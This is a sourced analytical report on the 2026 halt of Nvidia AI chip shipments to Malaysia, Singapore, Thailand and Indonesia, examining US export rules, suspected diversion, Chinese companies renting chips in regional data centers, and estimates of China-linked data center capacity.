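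Chinese companies may also have bought chips openly through foreign subsidiaries. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that such sales need a license, and presented it as a clarification. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, saw it as an admission of a gap. He said that Chinese subsidiaries had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a license, "very likely at scale", according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026). The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had. A phrase such as "routes that Chinese firms are believed to use" could easily cover these purchases, although they are neither smuggling nor rental.

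The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports* says Nvidia also removed more than half of the previous buyers, especially neoclouds, from its "white list" of approved customers in Asia. They could reapply after making changes. This report too came from the Financial Times and three unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, Nvidia sent staff to data centers, verified contracts and interviewed end users. A site visit can show whether the servers are still in the building. Contracts and interviews could also reveal a Chinese renter, so the checks may have helped Nvidia detect rentals too, though the reported aim was to keep the chips out of China.

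The white list makes it less likely that Nvidia halted shipments because it suspected particular buyers. The customers still on the list in Singapore and Malaysia had already passed Nvidia's checks, and the halt apparently stopped their orders too. If Nvidia had been worried only about smuggling by its customers, it could have removed the doubtful ones from the list, as it had done before. This argument is weaker for Thailand and Indonesia, which the reports about the white list do not mention.

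Diversion explains the rule better than it explains Nvidia's own decision. BIS cited diversion as its reason for requiring licenses in these countries, and the requirement then stopped shipments to approved and unapproved buyers alike. On this account, the government's fear of diversion led to the halt.

### Megaspeed

Reports most often link the halt to the scandal around Huang through Megaspeed. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rents out computing power at its data centers. US investigators suspect it of diverting some of its best chips to China, and the Justice Department is investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed.

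Huang said Nvidia's suspicions began with a site visit. New servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data center installs them, and Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff look inside all the boxes. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of customers Nvidia does not sell to. The Korea Times reports that Teter's testimony, the day before the Senate hearing, contradicted Huang's, but does not make clear on which points.

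Huang's defense of Megaspeed also became more guarded within two days, according to *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026). In his written statement for December 1, he said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips to China. In the one for December 3, he said only that he "did not believe" it was diverting them. The later statement would remain true even if investigators proved that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. Huang also told senators that he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips.

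Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his own department, the State Department, the War Department and the US Trade Representative had for months backed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026), published on November 14. By November 24 Washington had blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies. That day, CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Malaysian data centre operators were being advised not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The advice matters because a US blacklisting restricts the supply of American goods, while a Malaysian landlord can deny a company the building and electricity it needs to run servers it already owns.

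Megaspeed is weak evidence for either explanation of the halt. It was in the rental business and US officials suspected it of diversion, so a reporter could cite it in support of both. Washington could also cut off seven companies without stopping deliveries to four countries. Basic numbers on the suspected diversion are missing too. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) lists how many chips may have reached China, and how, among the subjects on which senators pressed Huang for answers at the hearing.

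### Which countries and which buyers

One way to compare the explanations is to ask which countries each of them would lead one to expect.

| | Malaysia and Singapore | Thailand and Indonesia | Brazil | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported shipment halt | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Country license requirement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remote-access control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
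| Nvidia's reported white-list checks | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

The country license requirement fits the reports best, and the only mismatch is that they don't mention Brazil. If the requirement was the cause, shipments to Brazil should have stopped too, and perhaps they did. The three sources may have known only about Asian orders, or non-American companies may have had few pending orders in Brazil. In either case, Brazil's absence from the reports would not be evidence about Nvidia's motives.

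If Nvidia did treat Brazil differently, it must have had some additional concern about Southeast Asia. That concern could have been rental, given what Scott said about the region a week later, or diversion, since the alleged Supermicro scheme ran through a Southeast Asian company. Brazil's absence is therefore some evidence that more than the license requirement was involved, but it does little to show which concern it was.

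It would help more to know whether Nvidia also stopped orders from buyers with no Chinese customers. Reuters' summary refers to buyers in the four countries and makes no exception for them. Read literally, a Malaysian university waiting for servers would be in the same position as a neocloud with ByteDance as its main tenant. Chinese rental can't be the direct reason for blocking the university's order, but the country license requirement covers it. However, this reading relies on one sentence in a summary, which may leave out exceptions Nvidia made.

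Shipments to American buyers would be an even better test, because neither part of the rule requires a license for servers going to a US cloud company with no Chinese customers. If servers kept reaching Microsoft after November 19, Nvidia was probably just following the license requirement. If they stopped too, Nvidia went further than the rule required, perhaps because it was unsure who would use the chips or feared another scandal. The Reuters summary does not distinguish American buyers from the rest.

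## Documented cases of Chinese companies renting in the region

Chinese companies were renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia well before the shipment halt. Journalists and analysts have linked four by name to data centers in the region: ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and INF Tech. ByteDance was probably the largest renter. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times or the New York Times. Several reports describe chips that the renter was not yet using.

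The amounts of money in the table can't be added up, because some are rent and others are the cost of buying the servers.

| Renter | Server owner and site | Chips | Money | Status when reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | Oracle, Johor area | 600–700 MW forecast for mid-2026 | Unknown | In use and growing (June 2025) |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | About $2.5 billion for hardware | Planned, first payments made (March 2026) |
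| Tencent | Oracle, several sites | About 100,000, model unknown | About $7 billion in rent over five years | Signed (October 2026) |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s | Part of about $3 billion in rent worldwide | Planned (December 2026) |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | About $100 million for hardware | Available to the renter |
| Alibaba | Speedmatrix, YTL site in Johor | Unknown | Unknown | In use at some point before November 2026 |
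| Unnamed Chinese company | Unnamed, Malaysia | About 300 servers | Unknown | Used in 2025 |

### ByteDance and Oracle in Johor

Oracle, an American software company, grew its cloud business quickly by renting out AI chips in bulk. Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, a SemiAnalysis article, identified ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer for these chips. They believed ByteDance used AI chips on a scale comparable to the US hyperscalers. In their view, ByteDance's growth in the region had turned Johor, Singapore and Batam into the world's second-largest AI data center hub. They expected the largest cluster shared by ByteDance and Oracle to reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year, and possibly 2,000 megawatts by 2028.

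SemiAnalysis follows construction by satellite and tracks orders for Nvidia's server racks. Satellite pictures can show that a building is finished and how much cooling equipment it has, but not who uses the chips inside. Ontiveros and colleagues relied at least partly on industry opinion to identify the users, writing that it was "widely believed" that most of Oracle's AI chips in Southeast Asia went to ByteDance. That may have been true in June 2025, but Tencent has since become a large Oracle customer in the region too.

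One of Oracle's main landlords there is DayOne, which began as the international arm of the Chinese data center company GDS. ByteDance was by far DayOne's largest customer by committed power in 2025, and Oracle was second. Oracle's halls presumably contain chips that it rents out. It is less clear what ByteDance's halls contain, because a seller would have needed a US license to deliver advanced chips to ByteDance itself. They might contain ordinary servers for TikTok, or AI chips that belong to another cloud company.

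Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), an entry in the research institute's directory of large AI data centers, estimates the computing power of DayOne's campus at Nusajaya in Johor. It gives about 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 in October 2026, when the campus had 473 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI based these estimates on satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. For the October estimate, it assumed that DayOne would need six months to finish and fill the final four buildings, which looked mostly complete in April.

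Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown and doesn't name a user. Given who DayOne's main customers are, much of the campus may well be part of the cluster that SemiAnalysis described. But nobody has published a contract confirming this, and the shared cluster could also extend to other sites.

### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

The best-supported case involves Aolani Cloud, a Singapore neocloud that started in late 2023. On March 12, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* identifies the systems as GB200 racks with 72 chips each, for a total of 36,000 B200s. Aolani would own and operate the racks, and Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, would supply them. According to Reuters, the cost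 would probably exceed $2.5 billion.

The Journal attributed the plan to unnamed sources. An Aolani spokesperson told the paper that the company had roughly $100 million worth of hardware at the time. Nvidia did not object to the deal and said that US export rules deliberately allowed companies to build and run such clouds outside the controlled countries.

ByteDance had already been renting H100 servers in Malaysia from Aolani since February 2025, though $100 million buys only a few thousand chips. The much larger Blackwell cluster was still a plan in March 2026. The first payments had reportedly gone through, but it wasn't clear who was financing the rest.

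It is unclear from Aolani's later announcements how many of the 36,000 chips arrived. In September 2026, Aolani (2026) announced that it would work with Nvidia to deploy 22,000 more chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000. That implies it had about 26,000 chips before the expansion, about 10,000 fewer than the Journal had reported for ByteDance alone. The order may have shrunk, or Aolani may not yet have received all of it. A lack of electricity is an unlikely reason, because the full order would draw about 64 megawatts and Aolani had committed to about 80 megawatts in Malaysia for 2026.

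ByteDance was also not the only customer for those chips. Earlier in September, Aolani had agreed to supply computing power to FriendliAI, a San Francisco company that runs AI models for other businesses (Aolani, 2026). Aolani's whole fleet therefore should not be counted as rented by Chinese companies, although ByteDance probably accounted for most of it.

In October 2026 Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia, with operations to begin in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). Letters of intent are usually not binding, so the 500 megawatts are better evidence of Aolani's ambitions than of its capacity. The November rule then made Aolani's expansion in Malaysia depend on US licenses. The Philippines is not on BIS's list, so the part of the September expansion planned there needs a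 license only if it will serve large Chinese customers.

ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* describes the discussions as parallel talks. The table omits this cluster because there is no report of a signed contract.

### Tencent, Oracle and Nscale

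Tencent's deal with Oracle is the largest rental in the region with a published chip count. Dina (2026), in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, summarizes a Financial Times report that Tencent had signed a five-year lease for about 100,000 advanced chips in several Oracle data centers in Southeast Asia. The rent is about $7 billion, and Tencent is paying about 30 percent upfront.

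Neither Oracle nor Tencent has publicly confirmed the deal or named the chips (Patrizio, 2026, *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*). Oracle's cloud offers chips from both Nvidia and its rival AMD, so the deal may not be entirely an Nvidia rental. Tencent would pay about $70,000 per chip over five years, while the owner of the Blackwell racks that INF Tech used paid roughly $43,000 per chip. Oracle could be renting out Blackwell chips at this price, or older or cheaper ones.

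Tencent's accounts provide some indirect support for the report. The company's cash flow was negative by about $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, reportedly for the first time in over a decade, and its chief financial officer blamed heavy spending on AI infrastructure and prepayments for computing power. The upfront payment to Oracle would also be about $2.1 billion. The match is probably a coincidence, since Tencent had many other expenses, but the prepayments suggest that it was renting computing power on a large scale from some provider.

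It is unclear how many of the 100,000 chips are running. Dina writes as though they are already in Oracle's data centers, while Patrizio expects the upfront payment to help Oracle build out those data centers. Both could be partly right.

Under the November rule, new chips for Tencent's AI work need a license before delivery, while Oracle has until February 2027 to get one for computing power it was already supplying.

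Tencent also plans to rent about 6,000 GB300s, a newer Blackwell model, from the British neocloud Nscale in Indonesia. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) describes this as one of several agreements between Nscale and Chinese companies, worth about $3 billion in total. Only part of this is for Southeast Asia, because ByteDance's leases with Nscale are in Iceland and Norway. Nscale had also discussed a deal with Alibaba, but it was apparently not final.

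This report, too, came from the Financial Times and unnamed sources. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) labels it a rumor from a credible outlet, which seems fair. It appeared on December 1, five days after the news of the halt. Nscale does not qualify for the exemption for US companies, so if the servers for Tencent had not left the factory by November 19, they need a license under both parts of the rule.

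### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech is a much smaller renter, but the Wall Street Journal traced its chips through every company that handled them. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, the server maker that later supplied Aolani. Aivres then sold 32 GB200 racks, with 72 chips each (2,304 in total), for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, which installed them in Jakarta.

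Indosat bought the racks after it had found its Chinese customer, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. This suggests that Indosat bought them because of Chinese demand and wasn't just renting out spare capacity. The chips stayed in Jakarta and INF Tech used them remotely, although PC Gamer wrongly describes them as having made their way to China.

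INF Tech develops AI for finance and health care. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal. The ownership of Aivres was probably more awkward for Washington, because a third of Aivres's parent company belongs to Inspur, a Chinese server company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers.

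In the Carnegie article, Tan judges that a cluster of this size is suited to adapting a frontier model but not to training one from scratch. That assessment fits INF Tech's business well. Adapting a model means training it further on specialized data, such as medical records, which takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

The judgment is right about the largest models of 2026 but too broad as a general claim. INF Tech's chips have the combined peak speed of about 5,300 H100s, enough to complete the final training of DeepSeek's V3 in about three weeks. The experiments before a final training run take much more computing power than the run itself, and frontier models have grown far larger since 2024. But Tencent's deal with Oracle covers more than 40 times as many chips as INF Tech had.

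### Alibaba in Johor and the engineers with hard drives

The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor (cited in Tan Ai Leng, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, The Business Times, Singapore, 2026). The Malaysian conglomerate YTL owns the building. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, which became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

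The rental could have been very large, but there's no way to tell without a chip count. The size of the site doesn't help much, because YTL expected many different customers there. In 2025, YTL was planning a total of 605 megawatts at the site, according to The Star's *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions*.

This rental could end without anyone enforcing the November rule. Speedmatrix is one of the seven blacklisted companies that Malaysia advised data centers not to host. If YTL follows that advice, Alibaba will lose access to those chips even if it used them lawfully.

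In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data, the Wall Street Journal reported that June. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center to process the data. If each server had the usual eight chips, they were using about 2,400. The reports do not name the data center or the engineers' employer. Malaysia said it was looking into the matter, according to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025).

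The hard drives were not essential, since engineers can also send training data over a network. They may have been faster for a very large amount of data, or less conspicuous. The story matters mainly because people came from China to use the servers and trained AI on them. Asia Times notes that the trip did not appear to break any law.

### Few named cases in Singapore and Thailand

Singapore and Thailand, where the halt also applied, hardly appear in these reports. The Financial Times has reported that Chinese companies train models in Singapore, but it did not identify a site. Some of the Oracle data centers in Tencent's deal may also be in Singapore. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies and data center operators are expanding in Thailand, but this does not establish that they are renting Nvidia chips there.

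Rentals in Singapore are also easy to overcount, because Chinese companies sign contracts there for chips elsewhere. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that Spring (SG), ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore, had a contract with Nscale for chips in Norway.

Few cases of Chinese companies renting in Thailand have been documented. This is weak evidence against the rental explanation of the halt, since the country license requirement would explain Thailand's inclusion even if no Chinese companies rented there. The evidence is weak because journalists have paid far more attention to Johor and may have missed Thai cases. Indonesia provides no such evidence, since INF Tech was already renting there and Tencent and ByteDance were interested in doing so.

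### Training models and serving users

A developer needs many chips in one place for weeks or months to train a model. Serving users, which engineers call inference, requires chips for as long as people use the model, but those chips can be spread over many sites. Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia for both purposes, although the evidence for training is better.

According to TechSpot's summary of a Financial Times report, people with direct knowledge said in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were doing parts of the large-scale training of their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The models, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, were among the world's leading models at the time. The shift abroad had sped up since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. A data center executive in Singapore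 called the move "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

DeepSeek was an exception, because it had bought enough Nvidia chips before the export bans to keep training in China. The report does not give the share of the training done abroad or the number of chips, but if the sources were right, the rentals were already contributing to China's best models a year before the November rule. That makes BIS's concern about frontier training look reasonable, whether or not its threshold is right.

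Gary Wojtaszek, a director of both GDS and DayOne, described the same practice. He told Asia Times that Chinese companies cannot import the chips, "but you can export your data to train your model" and then bring it back. Wojtaszek has an interest in presenting the business as normal, but DayOne's largest customer is ByteDance, so he is in a good position to know what Chinese tenants do in the region.

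According to TechSpot, the same companies increasingly used Chinese chips to serve users inside China. ByteDance wanted the Aolani cluster for research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from customers around the world. Tencent's executives have said that new computing power would go first to training larger Hunyuan models and then to running them, and that Tencent might later rent some of it out through its own cloud. They were describing new capacity in general, so the Oracle chips may not follow exactly this order.

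Other Chinese demand has little to do with language models. ByteDance opened the first phase of a data center complex in Johor in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. According to The Star, Chinese companies have long stored data in Malaysia for their foreign social media, video and shopping apps. By April 2025, the head of a Malaysian technology trade association was saying that Chinese companies mainly wanted new data centers for training AI and storing the data it produces. The older uses continued alongside this new investment.

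This matters most for ByteDance and Oracle because no published estimate divides their chips in Johor among training models, answering chatbot users and choosing videos for TikTok. The November rule exempts choosing videos, so if that was a large part of ByteDance's use, the remote-access control would affect its rentals less than their total size suggests.

### What a list of cases can and cannot show

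Chinese companies certainly rented computing power in the region, and at least one, ByteDance, did so on a very large scale. Even without the Oracle estimates, ByteDance had rented Aolani's H100s for a year and was planning a Blackwell cluster more than 100 times the size of the November rule's threshold. The evidence from Norway strengthens the case that ByteDance is a major renter because it comes from company filings. Spring (SG) alone provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Most of the evidence from Southeast Asia still consists of newspaper reports that cite unnamed sources.

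Neither Dell nor Supermicro, the two server makers named in the Financial Times report on the halt, appears as a supplier in the best-documented rentals. Aivres built the racks for Aolani and Indosat, and Oracle saves money by ordering its servers directly from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. The Financial Times may have mentioned Dell and Supermicro only as examples, so the halt could well have covered Aivres and Foxconn too. If it did not, Nvidia's instruction missed the suppliers of some of the biggest Chinese renters, which would be odd for a measure aimed at rentals.

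These reports don't show what share of the region's demand for computing power is Chinese. Journalists look for the biggest and most controversial deals, and since 2022 a Chinese company using banned chips has been more newsworthy than a Malaysian bank using the same ones. Someone who read only about ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba would therefore overestimate the Chinese share. American demand gets less scrutiny, but it is growing too. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*, reports that OpenAI has a multi-year contract for dedicated capacity at two Malaysian sites.

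Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* (2026) reports that Nscale had not disclosed its Chinese deals, and Nscale's filings for a US stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly. Other rentals, especially small ones, have probably gone unreported. A newspaper is unlikely to cover a start-up that rents 200 chips for a few months, but hundreds of such start-ups could use as much computing power as one large renter.

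Adding up the reported chips would not give even a reliable minimum. The 36,000 B200s may not all have arrived, Tencent's 100,000 may include chips from AMD, and the 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia may now never get a license.

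## Counts of data center capacity and its tenants

Another way to measure the Chinese share is to estimate how much of the region's total data center capacity is China-linked. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) published the most complete estimate of this kind in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* on November 24, two days before the news of the shipment halt. She estimated that 32 percent of live capacity, meaning data centers already operating, in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia was China-linked. This base case uses the owners and tenants she could identify. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent.

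The range is wide because data center operators rarely name their tenants. Garcia Herrero writes that the share is hard to determine because "there is no public data". Her base case is therefore one economist's estimate, and readers can't easily check which buildings she assigned to which companies.

### From 32 to 63 percent

If both percentages describe the same total, 32 percent of the capacity has a known link to China, 31 percent has unknown tenants and the remaining 37 percent has no such link. Chinese companies then account for about 46 percent of the capacity whose tenants are known (32 of 69 points). If the unknown part splits the same way, it adds another 14 points, and the Chinese share for the whole region is also about 46 percent. This calculation is only an illustration and is not Garcia Herrero's.

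The Chinese share could be higher among unknown tenants than among known ones, because Chinese companies have had good reasons to rent quietly and Nscale did not disclose its Chinese deals. But it could also be lower, since organizations such as Thai banks and Indonesian hospital groups don't usually announce where they keep their servers either. If unknown tenants were Chinese only half as often as known ones, the Chinese share for the region would be about 39 percent.

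The subtraction may also be wrong. Garcia Herrero gives the 32 percent as a share of "live capacity" and the 63 percent as a share of "total data center capacity". If the second total includes buildings under construction, the 31-point difference does not measure the unknown part of live capacity. She probably meant the same total, since she presents the figures as the two ends of one estimate. The 46 percent depends on that assumption.

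She does not give the total in megawatts. The four countries together had about 4,000 megawatts at the end of 2025, according to the *Analysis Report on Computing Power Center Service Providers in Southeast Asia* (2026) from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese state research institute. Of that total, 32 percent is about 1,300 megawatts and 63 percent is about 2,500. Both amounts were probably higher by November 2026, because the region was building data centers quickly.

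### What makes a data center China-linked

Garcia Herrero's base case counts a data center as linked to China through either its owner or its tenant. As in the Johor example, the company that uses the chips may be neither. The count overstates Chinese use if a Chinese operator leases a hall to Microsoft, and understates it if an American operator leases a hall to Oracle and Oracle rents the chips to ByteDance.

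This problem is bigger in Southeast Asia than in the United States. According to Garcia Herrero, companies had built 48 percent of live US capacity for their own use as of June 2026, but only 16 percent in Southeast Asia. The other 84 percent is colocation, where it is hard to tell from the owner's name who uses the servers.

Garcia Herrero calculates that two colocation operators, Bridge Data Centres and DayOne, hold 35 percent of the capacity of the ten largest operators. If those ten held 70 percent of the region's capacity, for example, Bridge and DayOne would account for about 25 percent of it, and most of the 32 percent would depend on how one classifies these two companies.

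Neither DayOne nor Bridge is simply a Chinese company. DayOne began as part of China's GDS, but *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) describes it as based in Singapore. A Malaysian market report by the property consultancy Knight Frank (2023) lists Bridge as a subsidiary of the Chinese operator Chindata. The US private equity firm Bain Capital took Chindata private that year, so a count by ultimate owner would have classed Bridge as American.

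Garcia Herrero ties both companies to China mainly through their tenant ByteDance. Tenancy seems the right test for a question about rentals, though having ByteDance as a tenant does not make all of their capacity Chinese. Oracle's part of DayOne's capacity should count as Chinese only to the extent that Oracle rents the chips to Chinese companies.

Official investment statistics have a similar weakness. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority named the United States as the largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with around 38 billion each (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). These amounts apparently cover all industries. Even figures limited to data centers would not measure the Chinese share, because an investment by DayOne could be counted as Singaporean.

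### Differences among the four countries

Garcia Herrero writes that more than 45 percent of capacity in Malaysia and Thailand is linked to China, but it is unclear whether she means each country or the two combined. Either way, the figure limits how much the base case leaves for the other two countries.

| Country | Live capacity at the end of 2025 (MW) | Leading independent operators and their combined share |
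| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 1,400 | Keppel, Nxera and STT GDC: 55 percent |
| Malaysia | 1,063 | Bridge, Vantage, EdgeConneX, AirTrunk and Princeton Digital Group: over 58 percent |
| Indonesia | 900 | DCI Indonesia: 36 percent |
| Thailand | 620 | True IDC, DayOne, Haoyang, Bridge and ZDATA: 84 percent, by size of planned investment |

All the figures in the table come from CAICT. By these figures, 45 percent of the capacity in Malaysia and Thailand is about 760 megawatts. The base case for all four countries is about 1,270 megawatts, which leaves roughly 520 megawatts for Singapore and Indonesia, or at most 23 percent of their capacity. If Malaysia's capacity has grown much faster than the others' since 2025, the percentage for Singapore and Indonesia must be lower.

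The operators' market shares fit this pattern. Local companies lead in Singapore and Indonesia. In Thailand, DayOne and Bridge account for about 30 percent of the planned investment that CAICT compares, and the total rises to about 60 percent if Haoyang and ZDATA are also China-linked. The Chinese share therefore seems to vary widely among the four countries, although the shipment halt covered all of them.

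The Thai figure also helps explain why Garcia Herrero ranks the country with Malaysia, even though journalists have documented few cases of Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in Thailand. Much of the Chinese presence there may consist of owners and investors. ByteDance is among Thailand's largest data center investors and plans to spend nearly $4 billion, according to the research company BMI, cited by TechNode Global. A building that ByteDance pays for is China-linked on any definition, but like ByteDance's halls in Johor, it may hold ordinary servers.

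Thailand is also catching up. In September 2025 The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025) put Malaysia's share of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia's five main growth markets at more than two-thirds. Huxiu's *柔佛数据中心在运容量亚太第一，承接新加坡溢出需求* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Johor, reports that by mid-2026 the property company Cushman & Wakefield counted 2,382 megawatts under construction in the region, with 1,039 (44 percent) in Malaysia and 859 (36 percent) in Thailand. The two counts may cover different countries, but Thailand was building more capacity than it had in operation at the end of 2025.

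The country totals are estimates. CAICT extrapolated the Malaysian and Indonesian figures from official 2024 statistics and past growth, and based the Thai figure on investment amounts. The Malaysian figure, at least, agrees with other sources. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), gives 860 to 1,000 megawatts for the same date.

CAICT's ranking of operators is harder to accept, because its top five in Malaysia leaves out DayOne, one of the two operators that matter most for the Chinese share. The five companies it names together hold 58 percent of capacity, so the smallest of them can't hold more than 12 percent, or about 125 megawatts. The chips that Epoch AI estimated for DayOne's Nusajaya campus in January 2026 would need more than 200 megawatts. CAICT relied on public data about the capacity that operators had officially reported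 as running, and DayOne may have reported less than Epoch AI inferred from images.

### Other estimates of the Chinese share

*Beyond the spillover*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, attributes 70 percent of hyperscaler demand in Asia outside mainland China to Western cloud providers and 30 percent to Chinese cloud and platform companies. The Chinese share is the figure closest to Garcia Herrero's 32 percent, though the resemblance is mostly a coincidence. McKinsey measures demand only from very large companies, so its split leaves out local businesses and may leave out neoclouds such as Aolani. It also covers a much larger area, which includes Osaka and Mumbai.

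The larger area covered by McKinsey's figure probably lowers the Chinese percentage. Chinese companies are less prominent in Japan and India than in Johor, and Amazon alone has put $15.5 billion into its data centers around Tokyo and Osaka. If half of the demand McKinsey measures were in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies made up 10 percent of the other half, they would have to make up 50 percent in Southeast Asia for the average to be 30 percent. The real proportions are unknown, but McKinsey's figure is compatible with a Chinese share in Southeast Asia well above 30 percent.

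Chai (2026), in *Behind Malaysia’s Data Centre Boom*, a report for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, argues that counts of hyperscalers understate the Chinese presence in Malaysia. These counts suggest a rough balance between American and Chinese companies, but company filings show that colocation centers also host substantial Chinese workloads. With these included, Chai thinks Chinese workloads "may rival or exceed American ones", which fits Garcia Herrero's figure for Malaysia. Chai compares Chinese workloads only with American ones, so they could exceed American workloads and still make up less than half of the total.

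The ratings agency S&P does not give a percentage, but one of its directors told reporters on November 25 that data centers in Johor were significantly exposed to the new rule because Chinese companies lease many of them, according to Caixin's *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026). The director expected that some operators would have to look for new customers. S&P rates the debt of such companies, so it has reason to look closely at their tenants.

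Malaysian brokers have sounded less worried. In June 2026, after BIS issued its guidance on Chinese subsidiaries, the broker RHB wrote that the country's major data center builders mainly served non-Chinese hyperscalers. Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm* reports that RHB saw more risk for mechanical and electrical subcontractors with Chinese clients. RHB's view doesn't contradict S&P's, because RHB was assessing construction shares for investors. A Chinese operator that brings its own builders would hardly affect those shares, however much capacity it had.

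### Live capacity and reserved power

Sources disagree even about how much capacity there is, leaving nationality aside. Caixin reports that datacenterHawk, a research firm owned by S&P, counts 2,632 megawatts of live capacity in Johor, with 1,654 in multi-tenant data centers and 978 in hyperscale ones. Cushman & Wakefield counted 1,110 megawatts in the state in mid-2026.

The counts differ partly because of timing. Johor added 212 megawatts in the first half of 2026 by Cushman & Wakefield's count, and datacenterHawk's number appeared in late November. Cushman & Wakefield may also leave out data centers that hyperscalers run for themselves. Its figure covers only the power for computers, while datacenterHawk's may include cooling and other overheads. If overheads added 30 percent to the power for computers, the 1,654 megawatts in multi-tenant centers would include about 1,270 for computers,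 which is close to what Cushman & Wakefield's count would have reached by November at its first-half rate of growth.

NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026) reports the property company JLL's estimate that Malaysia would have about 2,100 megawatts of data center capacity by the end of 2026, up from 1,025 a year earlier. datacenterHawk already counts more than 2,100 megawatts in Johor alone.

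The Malaysian government's figure is about nine times as large as datacenterHawk's. On November 4, Investment Minister Johari Ghani said that the country's 117 data centers had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, Mustaffa reports. This cannot be live capacity, because AMRO puts the capacity of the whole power system in Peninsular Malaysia, where nearly all the data centers are, at 27,000 megawatts. The minister was presumably adding up the most power each site might eventually need, including buildings not yet built.

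Huxiu reports that Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), had approved 59 projects totaling 8,300 megawatts and had connected 4,500 megawatts to the grid, while the data centers were drawing 1,054 megawatts. New data centers use little of their connected capacity at first because tenants take months to install their servers and operators secure more electricity than they initially need.

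| Measure | Megawatts | A 500-megawatt tenant's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual load on TNB's grid | 1,054 | 47 percent |
| Live capacity in Johor, Cushman & Wakefield | 1,110 | 45 percent |
| Live capacity in Johor, datacenterHawk | 2,632 | 19 percent |
| Grid connections in operation, TNB | 4,500 | 11 percent |
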